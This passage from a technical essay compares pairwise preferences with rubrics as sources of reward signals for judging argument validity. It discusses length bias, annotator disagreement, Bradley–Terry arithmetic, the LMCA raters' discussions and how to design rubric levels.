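On average, about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the higher-level answer 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right only 54% of the time, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. A 13-point gap between individuals therefore becomes a 29-point gap between majorities. In the actual data, the pooled preferences put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 29 of the 30 tasks, and the pooled rubric scores did so on 17.

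Adding raters won't necessarily fix a rubric. Yang and colleagues explain that the average score converges on whatever the rubric's criteria imply, so if the criteria imply the wrong order, more raters only make that order more certain. Preferences have the same weakness when judges share a bias. The correlation is the more relevant figure for a developer who pools many judgements, but it doesn't show whether the judges share an insight or a prejudice.

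### Results with model graders

The researchers also gave both jobs to eight language models. All eight recovered the intended order better through preferences. The win rates for four of them were:

| Grader | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |

The rubric scores of all four models did worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues traced GPT-5.4's poor result to its deductions. On average, it awarded more points to excellent answers than to intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), so the excellent answers had a slightly lower total. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4's rubric scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. Much of this failure therefore came from how the rubric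 combined its criteria, which a developer can change.

The same correction raised the lawyers' figure only from 57% to 63%, so their rubric scores must have failed for some other reason.

### Length and missing criteria

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-level answer was longer. A grader that ignored the content and always chose the longer answer would have beaten every lawyer and model in the study. High win rates could therefore reflect good judgement or a preference for longer answers.

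To separate the two, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. Each lawyer again saw an excellent answer they had judged before, now paired with a new version of the lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers then assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else,

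0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the equations gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share due to everything else.

This doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and a model told to write more may have improved the lower-level answer. But with length balanced, the estimated win rate is 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved in the main study. This comparison is rough, because only a few lawyers returned and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. A habit of favouring longer answers might also explain some of the time saved.

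Most of the rubrics' criteria also failed to capture the differences that the prompt had introduced between answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on single criteria that awarded points, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, 80% of the items related to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. A rubric that described levels of depth and nuance might have done better, but the study tested only the rubrics that Harvey supplied.

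The study also changed two things at once. With the rubric, lawyers judged one answer criterion by criterion, while in the comparisons they judged two answers as wholes. The researchers would need overall ratings of single answers, or comparisons on one criterion at a time, to tell whether lawyers benefited from seeing two answers or from not having to follow a list of criteria.

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If comparisons worked by drawing on tacit expertise built up over a long career, the most experienced lawyers should have gained most from comparing. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less impressed by length or had a different idea of quality, but the result still gives little support to that explanation.

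It's also unclear how well prompted differences represent real ones. The prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be deep but imprecise. GPT-5.4 still did better with preferences on answers with mixed qualities (58% against 45%), but no lawyers judged those answers.

### From legal quality to validity

None of the six qualities is validity. The closest is clarity of reasoning, which the prompt defined as how explicitly the answer sets out its logical steps. But an argument can set out an invalid step explicitly, as the one about the policing policy did. The answers at all three levels could have been valid, or they could all have contained the same bad inference. The study is good evidence about overall legal quality, but it doesn't test whether lawyers would detect invalidity better by comparing answers.

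The length result is more worrying for judging validity than for judging legal work in general. Extra length can make a memo more useful, but it doesn't make a conclusion follow from the premises, and each added step is another place where an argument can fail. If preferences between arguments depend on length to a similar extent, a reward model trained on them will favour long arguments whether or not they are valid.

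Comparing two texts might help because each can reveal a flaw in the other. Someone who reads only Critique 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument may accept that the first premise contains a moral claim. Critique 3 places the moral claim in the second premise instead, so a rater who reads both has a reason to check. But comparing two critiques that make the same mistake won't expose it.

### Asking which argument is more valid

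Developers can ask judges to compare arguments on validity rather than overall quality. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify the attribute that judges compare. Ben, from the earlier example, preferred argument B despite seeing its flaw, but he would choose A if asked about validity. Carla missed the flaw, so she would still have to choose between two arguments that she thought valid.

Even perfect judges would often be in Carla's position, because strict validity doesn't come in degrees. If 80% of the arguments are valid and developers pair them at random, both are valid in 64% of pairs and both are invalid in 4%, so the question has no correct answer in 68% of pairs. Yang and colleagues told their lawyers to choose anyway, "even if it feels like a coin toss". That is reasonable for overall quality, where two answers nearly always differ somehow. For validity, a forced choice would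 bring back the annotators' taste in style or add random noise, and developers would train the reward model on those labels along with the meaningful ones.

Developers could let annotators answer "both valid" or "neither valid", but annotators would then be judging each argument separately rather than comparing the two. Developers could also ask which argument gives its conclusion more support or which has the more serious gap, since these, unlike validity, come in degrees. The answers would rank the arguments without showing which are valid, but developers could set a threshold by including some arguments that experts have already established as valid or invalid.

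Older datasets used pairwise comparisons to measure properties broader than validity. In 2016, Habernal and Gurevych collected about 16,000 pairs of web arguments, with both arguments in a pair on the same side of an issue, and asked crowd workers which was more convincing. They checked whether the answers formed a consistent order and used the results to clean the data. In 2019, Toledo and colleagues collected labels for about 6,300 single arguments and, separately, for 14,000 pairs, and found that the two sets of labels were surprisingly consistent. Scoring and comparing can therefore give similar results, although they didn't for the lawyers. But neither dataset isolated validity, and crowd workers can find an invalid argument convincing.

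### Preferences guided by a rubric

A rubric can also tell annotators what to look for while they compare. (Other researchers work in the opposite direction and derive rubrics from preferences.) Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, used rubric-guided comparisons to build a test for reward models, mainly on Chinese law:

1. For each question, legal annotators wrote a rubric based on a reference answer.
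2. About 30 language models wrote answers, and another model scored them against the rubric. A few tasks, such as predicting a prison sentence, used a formula instead.
3. The researchers paired answers with a clear gap in score, leaving out pairs that were too easy.
4. Law students compared the two answers in each pair, using the rubric as their main criterion. The researchers kept a pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic score.

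The result was 1,331 pairs. In a blind recheck of 5% of them, with ties allowed, two people gave the same label 79% of the time, even though they had a rubric and the pairs were chosen for a clear difference. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such split votes would learn a smaller difference in reward than one fitted to unanimous votes. There was no comparison group without a rubric, so we can't tell how much the rubric improved agreement.

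Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the finished test, choosing the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best specially trained reward model. Asking models to write their own rubric before choosing didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4o, but fell from 86.9% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 80.7% to 71.8% for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that these rubrics were too generic, which fits the poor results Gunjal and colleagues got with one general list for every prompt. Showing the judge a reference answer helped much more, raising Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to 91.8%.

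A preference-based reward model trained on about 39,000 legal pairs reached 73.0%, while Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, reached 75.7% when simply asked to compare the answers. This is disappointing for preferences, but the training labels came from GPT-5.2's scores, not from lawyers, so the result is weak evidence of what expert preferences could achieve.

Huang and colleagues told the students to judge mainly the final answer and to compare the reasoning only when the final answers were close in quality. A correct answer with an invalid argument could therefore beat a weaker answer with better reasoning. For this approach to produce validity labels, the students would have to judge the reasoning first, and the rubric would need criteria about whether each step follows.

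## Whether rubrics remove annotator disagreement

Annotators disagree about arguments both when they compare them and when they score them, and developers have to turn each disagreement into a reward. Supporters of rubrics expect annotators to disagree less when written descriptions of each score settle some questions in advance. Even if they are right, some disagreement will remain, so it matters how each kind of reward model handles it.

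### What a split vote becomes

Suppose 100 annotators compare arguments A and B, and 70 choose A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning equals A's share of the votes, so

σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 0.7

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

Very different groups could produce this 70–30 split. Perhaps all 100 annotators share a standard by which A is better, but each has a 30% chance of making a mistake. Or perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 70 annotators have a standard that favours A while 30 have one that favours B. The reward gap is 0.85 either way, because the loss depends only on the vote counts.

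Asking the same annotators again would show whether a 70/30 split came from random mistakes or from different standards. Annotators making random mistakes would repeat their first answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while annotators applying different standards would always repeat it. A dataset with one vote per annotator can't show which happened.

Training can then magnify the gap. Under the objective given earlier, with a penalty of size λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ). Suppose the starting model writes both equally often. If λ is 1, the trained policy writes A and B in a 7-to-3 ratio, matching the vote. If λ is 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. That's a good result if the 30 votes for B were mistakes, but if they came from a different standard, that standard now has almost no influence on what the policy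 writes.

The same arithmetic applies to a rubric. If 70 of 100 raters say an argument has no gap and 30 say it has one, a verifier fitted to their answers will learn a 0.7 probability that it has no gap, and the log-odds are again 0.85. If the developers keep only the majority label, they discard the 30 dissenting answers. A rubric therefore helps with disagreement only if raters split less often on its questions than on "which is better?"

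### Raters with different standards

Suppose that 60% of annotators care mostly about rigour and 40% mostly about readability. Argument A is rigorous but opaque, and argument B is readable but has a gap. If each annotator votes by their own standard, A's reward will be higher than B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call an influence like this hidden context because it affects the labels but the data don't record it. They show that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative, and that this ranking can contradict the majority's preference.

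To see how, add an argument C, which has the same gap as B and clumsier prose, but is still easier to read than A. The annotators who care about rigour rank the three A, B, C, and the others rank them B, C, A. The votes are:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first argument |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 100% |

If annotators see all three pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest reward, about 0.31 above A's. It predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, but 60% chose A. The fit gives each argument only one reward and has to match each argument's total number of wins. Adding a weak variant of B to the data reversed the ranking of A and B, although annotators' preferences between the two had not changed.

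A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and sets

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) )

where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z under the standard normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each item, and it can fit all three votes closely. A gets a higher mean than B or C but a very wide spread, so it beats each of them only about 60% of the time. B and C get narrow spreads, so B nearly always beats C.

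Developers can then choose whether to account for the spread when ranking the answers. If they rank by the mean, A comes first. If they rank by a low quantile, such as the reward an answer would exceed 90% of the time, B comes first because A does very badly with some annotators. The more cautious low-quantile ranking would be harmful here because it favours B, the argument with the gap.

Caution makes more sense with a single question on validity. Gaps in an argument are easy to miss, so if three raters out of ten report one, a developer might reasonably treat the argument as doubtful. But the developer can't tell from the disagreement alone whether those three found a real flaw or imagined one, as the writer of Critique 1 did with Aunt Dahlia's first premise.

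### Separate criteria and their weights

With a rubric, annotators judge rigour and readability separately. Those who care most about readability, like Ben in the earlier example, can still see whether an argument has a gap. If 95% of annotators agree that A has no gap, the log-odds for this criterion are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln(19), or about 2.9, which is seven times the value from preferences.

The 95% is an assumed figure, and it measures how many annotators agree rather than whether they are right. If 95% of annotators overlooked a gap in A, the log-odds would be just as high.

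Developers who only want to reward validity can stop there. Most also want arguments to be readable, so they have to combine the two criteria into one reward. Suppose A scores 0.95 for rigour and 0.10 for readability, while B scores 0.05 and 0.90. With weight w on rigour and 1 − w on readability,

reward(A) − reward(B) = 0.90w − 0.80(1 − w)

An annotator who cares mostly about rigour might set w to 0.75, which puts A ahead by 0.475. One who cares mostly about readability might set it to 0.25, which puts B ahead by 0.375. The average weight across the whole group is 0.55, which puts A ahead by only 0.135. The annotators disagree about the reward as much as before, even though they agree almost completely about both arguments.

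Fitting the weights to preferences doesn't avoid this, because the 60/40 split is in the preferences. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, fitted weights in this way. Their model scored each answer on eight general questions, for example whether it was clear, thorough and factually correct. They then searched for the weights that best reproduced the human choices in half of RewardBench, and tested them on the other half:

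| Method | Share of human choices reproduced |
|---|---|
| One question only ("Is the response helpful?") | 91.6% |
| Eight questions, equal weights | 91.0% |
| Eight questions, one set of fitted weights | 92.2% |
| Eight questions, separate weights for each of four kinds of task | 93.4% |

Splitting the judgement into equally weighted parts did slightly worse than asking a single broad question. Splitting helped only when the weights were right, and the best weights depended on the kind of task. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say their weights reflect the preferences in one dataset and shouldn't be expected to carry over to others.

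### Agreement with and without a rubric

The benefit of separate criteria depends on raters agreeing more about each criterion than about overall quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested something close to this with 15 experienced annotators and 20 queries. Each query came with two answers, and the annotators worked in three groups:

1. One group simply chose the better answer.
2. Another assessed each answer against a five-point quality specification before choosing.
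3. A third group answered 4 to 8 yes/no questions specific to the query before choosing. Four experienced annotators had written these questions to check that answers were accurate and supported by the retrieved documents.

| Method | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous queries | Queries with a near-even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 71% | 0.04 | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
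| Five-point specification | 80% | 0.32 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Specific yes/no questions | 86% | 0.52 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to more than two raters. The 71% agreement in the top row, among annotators who compared answers without guidance, is little better than chance. The counts fit a design in which five annotators judged each query and "agreement" means the share who sided with the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69% on that measure.

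Both kinds of guidance seem to have helped. The gap between the specification and the yes/no questions is less certain, because it depends on a few queries out of 20. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from having annotators judge something different. Annotators given the yes/no questions chose the answer that passed more of them 89% of the time, so they were mostly judging accuracy and support. Those who compared without guidance may also have been weighing style, length and completeness. If developers want a judgement of accuracy, the narrower question is an improvement. If they want overall quality, the raters may be agreeing about only part of it. The lawyers' pooled rubric scores in *JUDGMENTBENCH* suggest that agreement about the wrong thing is a real danger.

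A rubric can also leave a good deal of disagreement. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and society and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each. They had a rubric, a reference answer worth 5 points and half an hour of training, and they had to justify their scores. Even so, the two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. They were one point apart in 30.7% of cases and at least two points apart in 17.1%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the share within one point is 83.85%, slightly more than these figures imply.)

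This agreement is well above chance, since two people choosing scores at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. But the study had no group without a rubric, so we can't tell from it whether the rubric helped. The annotators spent only about two and a half minutes on each answer. Son and colleagues attribute some of the larger gaps to carelessness, citing very short or very long working times.

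The annotators agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best ones. A policy should produce fewer bad answers as it trains, so annotators may disagree more about its later answers. Son and colleagues averaged scores that were one point apart and discarded answers with larger gaps. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it also means the dataset doesn't test verifiers on the answers that annotators disagreed about most.

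Using fewer rating levels can raise measured agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal activations of an Italian language model to restore correct answers that a false claim in the prompt had suppressed. Two annotators rated the results independently, with a kappa of 0.68 on a two-level scale and 0.54 on a five-level one. The paper also reports 84% agreement on the two-level scale, which fits a kappa of 0.68 if chance agreement was 50%.

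Plain kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 1 and 5, while a two-level scale hides the difference between 4 and 5. The lower figure for five levels therefore doesn't mean that the annotators judged worse. Using two levels loses no detail for strict validity, which has only two values, but it loses some for argument strength.

Careful procedures can also improve agreement on comparisons. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 annotators with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, with at least three annotators for each pair. Annotators first had to match agreed answers on 80% of 20 practice pairs. They then read both reports in full and considered whether each answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was.

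Lv and colleagues set no weights for the four dimensions because they wanted to capture how people trade them off. But when the dimensions conflicted, they asked annotators to prioritize them in the order listed. This ranking would settle some disagreements between people like Ana and Ben, so it partly serves as a rubric.

Plenty of disagreement could still pass their checks, since they reviewed a batch only if its kappa was below 0.4. If each position wins half the time, a kappa of 0.4 means that two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. With three annotators per pair, that would happen if they were unanimous on 55% of pairs and split two to one on the other 45%. The final dataset contains only the majority's choice, so a reward model trained on it would treat a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one alike.

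Lv and colleagues used these labels to train a model that writes rubrics, rewarding rubrics that gave the preferred report a higher score. On pairs outside the training data, its rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time. The comparisons were hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreements among the annotators, but it's impossible to tell how many from the majority labels.

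### The LMCA rating test

None of these studies is about the quality of philosophical arguments, and in most of them raters worked alone. Cooper and colleagues had experts score arguments with a detailed rubric and then discuss their differences at length. They drew a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions from the LMCA dataset. Four raters scored all 52, a fifth scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. No rater could see the others' scores at this stage.

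The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and some more time in writing, discussing their scores and revising them. To measure how far apart two ratings are, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted sum of the differences:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two raters' values. If a critique is very unclear, only the overall and clarity terms count. A distance of 0 means identical ratings. Two raters gave one critique overall scores of 0.35 and 0.78 and also differed widely on its strength and correctness, so their distance was about 0.40.

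For each rater, the researchers calculated the average distance from the group's final average. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest:

| Ratings | 23 critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

After discussion, even the rater furthest from the final average was closer to it than most raters had been at the start. The final figures slightly overstate agreement, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. With four raters, someone who is 0.06 from the average is roughly 0.08 from the average of the other three.

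The initial scores are the better guide to what a rubric achieves by itself, since few annotation projects have time for hours of discussion. Three other raters each differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.14 to 0.16 on the critiques they had both rated. But these raters weren't typical annotators, since some of them had designed the rubric, and rating a short text took 5 to 15 minutes.

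Raters disagreed less about the order of critiques than about their scores. When a rater put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, Cooper and colleagues also calculated a penalty equal to the difference between the critiques' final scores. The average penalty for the initial ratings was only 0.007 to 0.024. There were few suitable pairs, so the researchers advise caution. But the result suggests that raters who disagree about whether a critique deserves 0.4 or 0.6 may still agree that it's better than another, which is what supporters of pairwise preferences would expect.

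The discussions reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. Another was about how much a critique added to what the position had already taken into account, and the last was about whether a thought experiment was convincing.

### Why the raters disagreed

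The reasons Cooper and colleagues give for disagreement, in the test and elsewhere in the dataset, fall into five groups. A better description of the levels would fix only some of them.

Some disagreements were slips, such as the misjudged correctness scores mentioned earlier, or cases where a rater overlooked a possible reading of the position. No description of a score level prevents these slips, because the rater already knows what the level means and has applied it carelessly. Rechecking the ratings helps, and so does averaging several raters' scores, as long as they don't all make the same slip.

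Differences of interpretation were probably the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. One position text was a blog post about self-locating beliefs, meaning beliefs about who and where one is. Raters debated whether the post was meant only to show that such beliefs still matter even to a pragmatist, or also to defend pragmatism. A critique of its pragmatist starting point is far more central on the second reading. Raters had this debate even though the post's author was one of the dataset's raters.

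Vague critiques cause a similar problem. A rater who already knows a good objection may read it into a critique that only hints at it, and language models sometimes make a correct point and then show in the next sentence that they haven't understood it. Better descriptions of the rubric's levels would do little to fix these problems. Clearer texts would help more, and developers could also ask raters to write down what they think the conclusion is before scoring.

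Raters also disagreed because they made different background assumptions. One position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The critique will seem strong to someone who thinks the position's proponent ignored this right, but will add little for someone who thinks the proponent had already accepted overriding it.

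A rubric could settle this with a rule. For example, a critique might get no credit for naming a drawback the position openly accepts unless it explains why the drawback is too serious. Raters would then agree more, although another rule might be just as sensible. Cooper and colleagues are considering more precise guidance on background knowledge, and they note that a fuller position text would show more clearly what the author had considered.

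Raters also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs before it counts as a refutation. Scores in the middle of the strength scale were hard to pin down, while near the ends even a small difference, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear reason. Better descriptions should help most with the middle scores, particularly if they include sample critiques that earn 0.4 and 0.6. Some vagueness would remain, because no set of examples covers every case.

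Disagreements that came from clashing intuitions were the hardest to write a rule for. For example, one position claims that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. A critique of this position compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree. Four raters agreed that the critique was fully central, but gave it 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83 for strength.

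The rubric requires raters to combine their own sense of whether a claim is intuitive with a guess about whether most people would agree. Cooper and colleagues admit that their own intuitions still influenced the scores. If raters estimated only how many people would share the intuition, they would probably agree more, but the score would then measure how persuasive the critique is to a particular population, which isn't a semantic property. Whether any of the four raters was mistaken depends on whether such a criterion has an objective answer. Differing intuitions caused far less disagreement than differing interpretations, though Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters' intuitions might have clashed more.

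Strict validity should avoid some of these problems. It has no middle range, and whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about freedom. Raters would still make slips like Carla's, and they could still interpret an argument differently. Given the argument that a policing policy must work because crime has fallen, a generous rater might assume an unstated premise that nothing else could have reduced crime, which would make the argument valid. A rule that raters must judge the premises as written would fix much of this, so validity may be a better subject for a rubric than strength. The LMCA test can't confirm this, because the raters didn't score validity.

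### Insight or conformity

The raters' scores moved closer together during the discussions, but that would happen whether the raters were learning from one another or giving in. Cooper and colleagues told them to revise a score only for reasons to do with the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. This was a sensible precaution, but people don't always know why they have changed their minds.

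The best evidence for insight comes from before the meetings. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings without seeing the other raters' scores, and her average distance from the group's final average fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see scores from the best language-model judges while she rechecked, but felt that they added little to the benefit of looking again. However, her own final scores are part of the group's average, so if she kept her rechecked scores, they pulled that average towards them.

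The three large disagreements that remained also count against simple conformity, since the raters were evidently willing to keep disagreeing after hours of discussion. But they may have held out only where they felt strongly and given way on smaller points.

The reported distances don't show why the raters' scores converged. Suppose four raters start at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. If they compromise, they will all end up near their original average of 0.4. If the rater who gave 0.8 noticed something the others missed, the others may move towards 0.8, raising the average. Cooper and colleagues compare both the initial and the final scores with the final average, so their figures don't show how far the average moved. Even a large move could mean that the group deferred to its most confident member.

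Researchers could test this by having two groups discuss the same critiques separately. If discussion produces insight, the two groups should end up with similar scores even where they started apart, whereas conformity should leave each group near its own starting average. Researchers could also give the raters new critiques to score alone. If the raters had learned something general from the discussions, such as how to treat drawbacks that a position already accepts, their initial scores should be closer together than their initial scores on the earlier critiques. The LMCA team keeps every original rating, and raters can note why they revised one, so researchers should be able to count how many revisions cite a specific oversight.

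## How rubrics and their verifiers are built

The LMCA raters settled disagreements more easily near the ends of the strength scale than in the middle, so the wording of the levels probably matters a lot. A rubric's author has to decide what a score applies to before writing the levels.

### Choosing what to score

A rubric can apply to a single step of an argument, to a whole proof, or to a critique of someone else's position. Scores for single steps show where an argument goes wrong, but they are hard to combine. If nine of a proof's ten steps follow and one doesn't, the average is 0.9, even though the proof fails. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but then a single mistake by the verifier can decide the result. A verifier that judges each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all ten steps right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Some faults also don't belong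 to any one step, such as when a proof treats two cases correctly and forgets a third.

A score for the whole proof can reflect the forgotten case, but it doesn't show where the fault is unless the verifier also explains its score. A critique's value depends on the position it attacks, so LMCA raters read the two together. For validity, the natural unit to score is a set of premises with one conclusion. In a long essay, someone has to pick out these sets before anyone can score them, and raters may disagree about that too.

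### The levels of the LMCA rubric

Cooper and colleagues score every dimension from 0 to 1 and describe three points on most of the scales. For the three dimensions that matter most here, the descriptions come to this:

| Dimension | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | The position collapses if the attacked claims are false | The position becomes clearly weaker but doesn't depend on the claims | The position loses nothing |
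| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks | It refutes about half of them, or makes a single claim about half as likely | It does no damage to them |
| Correctness | Everything the critique claims is true | Half of its statements are wrong | Every statement is wrong |

To score centrality, a rater assumes that the critique succeeds and judges how much that would weaken the position. Strength measures whether the critique does succeed. In one of the rubric's examples, the position claims that AI can remember everything and is therefore potentially very dangerous, and the critique describes an agent that remembers a lot but isn't very dangerous. If this counterexample works, it refutes the claim that a perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous, so the critique's strength is fairly high. But the position only claimed that such an agent could be dangerous, so the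 critique's centrality is very low.

When scoring strength, raters ignore how confident the critic sounds. "X is wrong for these reasons" and "X may be wrong for these reasons" get the same strength score if the reasons are the same. The more confident version may lose marks for correctness, since it claims more.

The correctness score covers everything in the critique, including remarks its argument doesn't depend on, and gives more weight to more important claims. When raters can't tell whether a claim is true, they enter their confidence in it. A critique with one true claim and one equally important claim that the rater thinks is 60% likely to be true would get (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. Raters must verify logical and mathematical claims where practical, but they may guess about facts that are hard to look up.

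A critique can be entirely correct but worthless because it makes only trivial points. It can also refute a position completely despite containing a false claim, perhaps in an unnecessary illustration. A verifier for validity similarly needs to assess an argument's premises separately from its inference, because the premises can all be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Why strength and centrality multiply

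As with the critique of approval voting, raters can divide the same judgement between strength and centrality in different ways. The product stays the same because it measures the total damage to the position. Imagine someone who fully believes the position. If the attacked claims turned out to be false, this person's confidence would fall by the centrality, c, to 1 − c. The critique persuades them to degree s, its strength, that the claims are false. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a confidence of

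(1 − s) · 1 + s · (1 − c) = 1 − s·c

The critique therefore refutes a share s·c of the position. The same rule works for the earlier example, in which X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and Z holds if either does. The centrality of an attack on X is 1/3. A critique of strength 0.5 halves the probability of X to 25%, so the probability of Z falls from 75% to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. This is a relative drop of one sixth, which equals s·c = 1/2 × 1/3.

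Multiplying centrality by strength also keeps a critic from losing marks for an extra point that fails. A critic who attacks only X and refutes it gets centrality 1/3 and strength 1. If the critic also attacks Y without success, centrality rises to 1, because Z would collapse if both attacks worked, and strength falls to 1/3. The product is 1/3 in both cases, and both critiques do the same damage.

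Raters start from this product when they choose an overall score, then adjust it. An insightful, well-written critique might rise from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by unclear and mistaken text might get only 0.5. The overall score therefore mixes how completely a critique refutes the argument with how well it is written, and a verifier trained on that score will probably learn to reward good writing to some extent.

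### Why the middle is hard to describe

At the ends of the strength scale, a rater can answer a yes/no question, such as whether the critique does any damage. The description of 0.5 covers both a critique that attacks two equally central claims and refutes one, and a critique that makes a single claim half as likely. The rater can count the refuted claims in the first case, but in the second they have to quantify their own confidence, and nothing in the text determines that number. The rubric also doesn't describe 0.4 or 0.6, so raters have to interpolate.

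One way to avoid this problem is to define the middle level by something a rater can look for in the text. For arguments, this could be the smallest addition that would repair the inference.

### A three-level rubric for "the conclusion follows"

A first draft might read:

- **1:** In every possible situation where the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true.
- **0.5:** The stated premises could be true and the conclusion false, but the argument becomes valid if we add a definition or fact that no informed reader would dispute.
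- **0:** To make the argument valid, we would have to add something that an informed reader could reject.

Only arguments at level 1 are valid in the strict sense. Level 0.5 is for invalid arguments whose authors left out something obvious.

Take this argument: "Every bill that raises a tax needs a two-thirds majority. This bill raises fuel duty. So this bill needs a two-thirds majority." A rater could score it as follows:

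1. Separate the premises from the conclusion. The first two sentences are premises and the third is the conclusion.
2. Look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. There is one, because the law could have counted fuel duty as a fee instead of a tax.
3. Find the smallest addition that rules this situation out. "Fuel duty is a tax" is enough.
4. Decide whether an informed reader could reject the addition. In a country where fuel duty is plainly a tax, nobody would, so the argument scores 0.5.

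If the author adds the missing sentence, the score rises to 1. The argument about the policing policy needs a much bigger premise, that nothing else could have reduced crime. An informed reader could easily reject that premise, so the argument scores 0, and a generous rater can't raise the score by assuming it.

The draft still has a loophole. "Paris is in France, so water is wet" would score 0.5, because adding the undisputed premise "water is wet" makes it valid. The author therefore needs a further rule that the added premise must not establish the conclusion by itself. A rater could get around that rule by adding "if Paris is in France, water is wet", so the rubric must also exclude premises that merely assert that the conclusion follows. Testing a draft on absurd arguments with true conclusions is a good way to find such gaps.

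Raters would probably disagree most about what an informed reader could reject. A developer who wants to reward only strict validity can avoid that question by merging levels 0.5 and 0.

### Getting rubrics from preference pairs

Experts can write one rubric for a whole dataset, as with LMCA, or one for each task, as with Harvey's legal rubrics. Both approaches take a lot of expert time. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write the rubrics from reference answers, but questions such as whether utilitarianism is true don't have an agreed reference answer. Several groups have therefore had models work out the criteria by comparing answers that people preferred with answers they rejected.

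Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, did this on a large scale:

1. They collected prompts with better and worse answers from public datasets. For some scientific and medical prompts, other reward models chose the better and worse answers.
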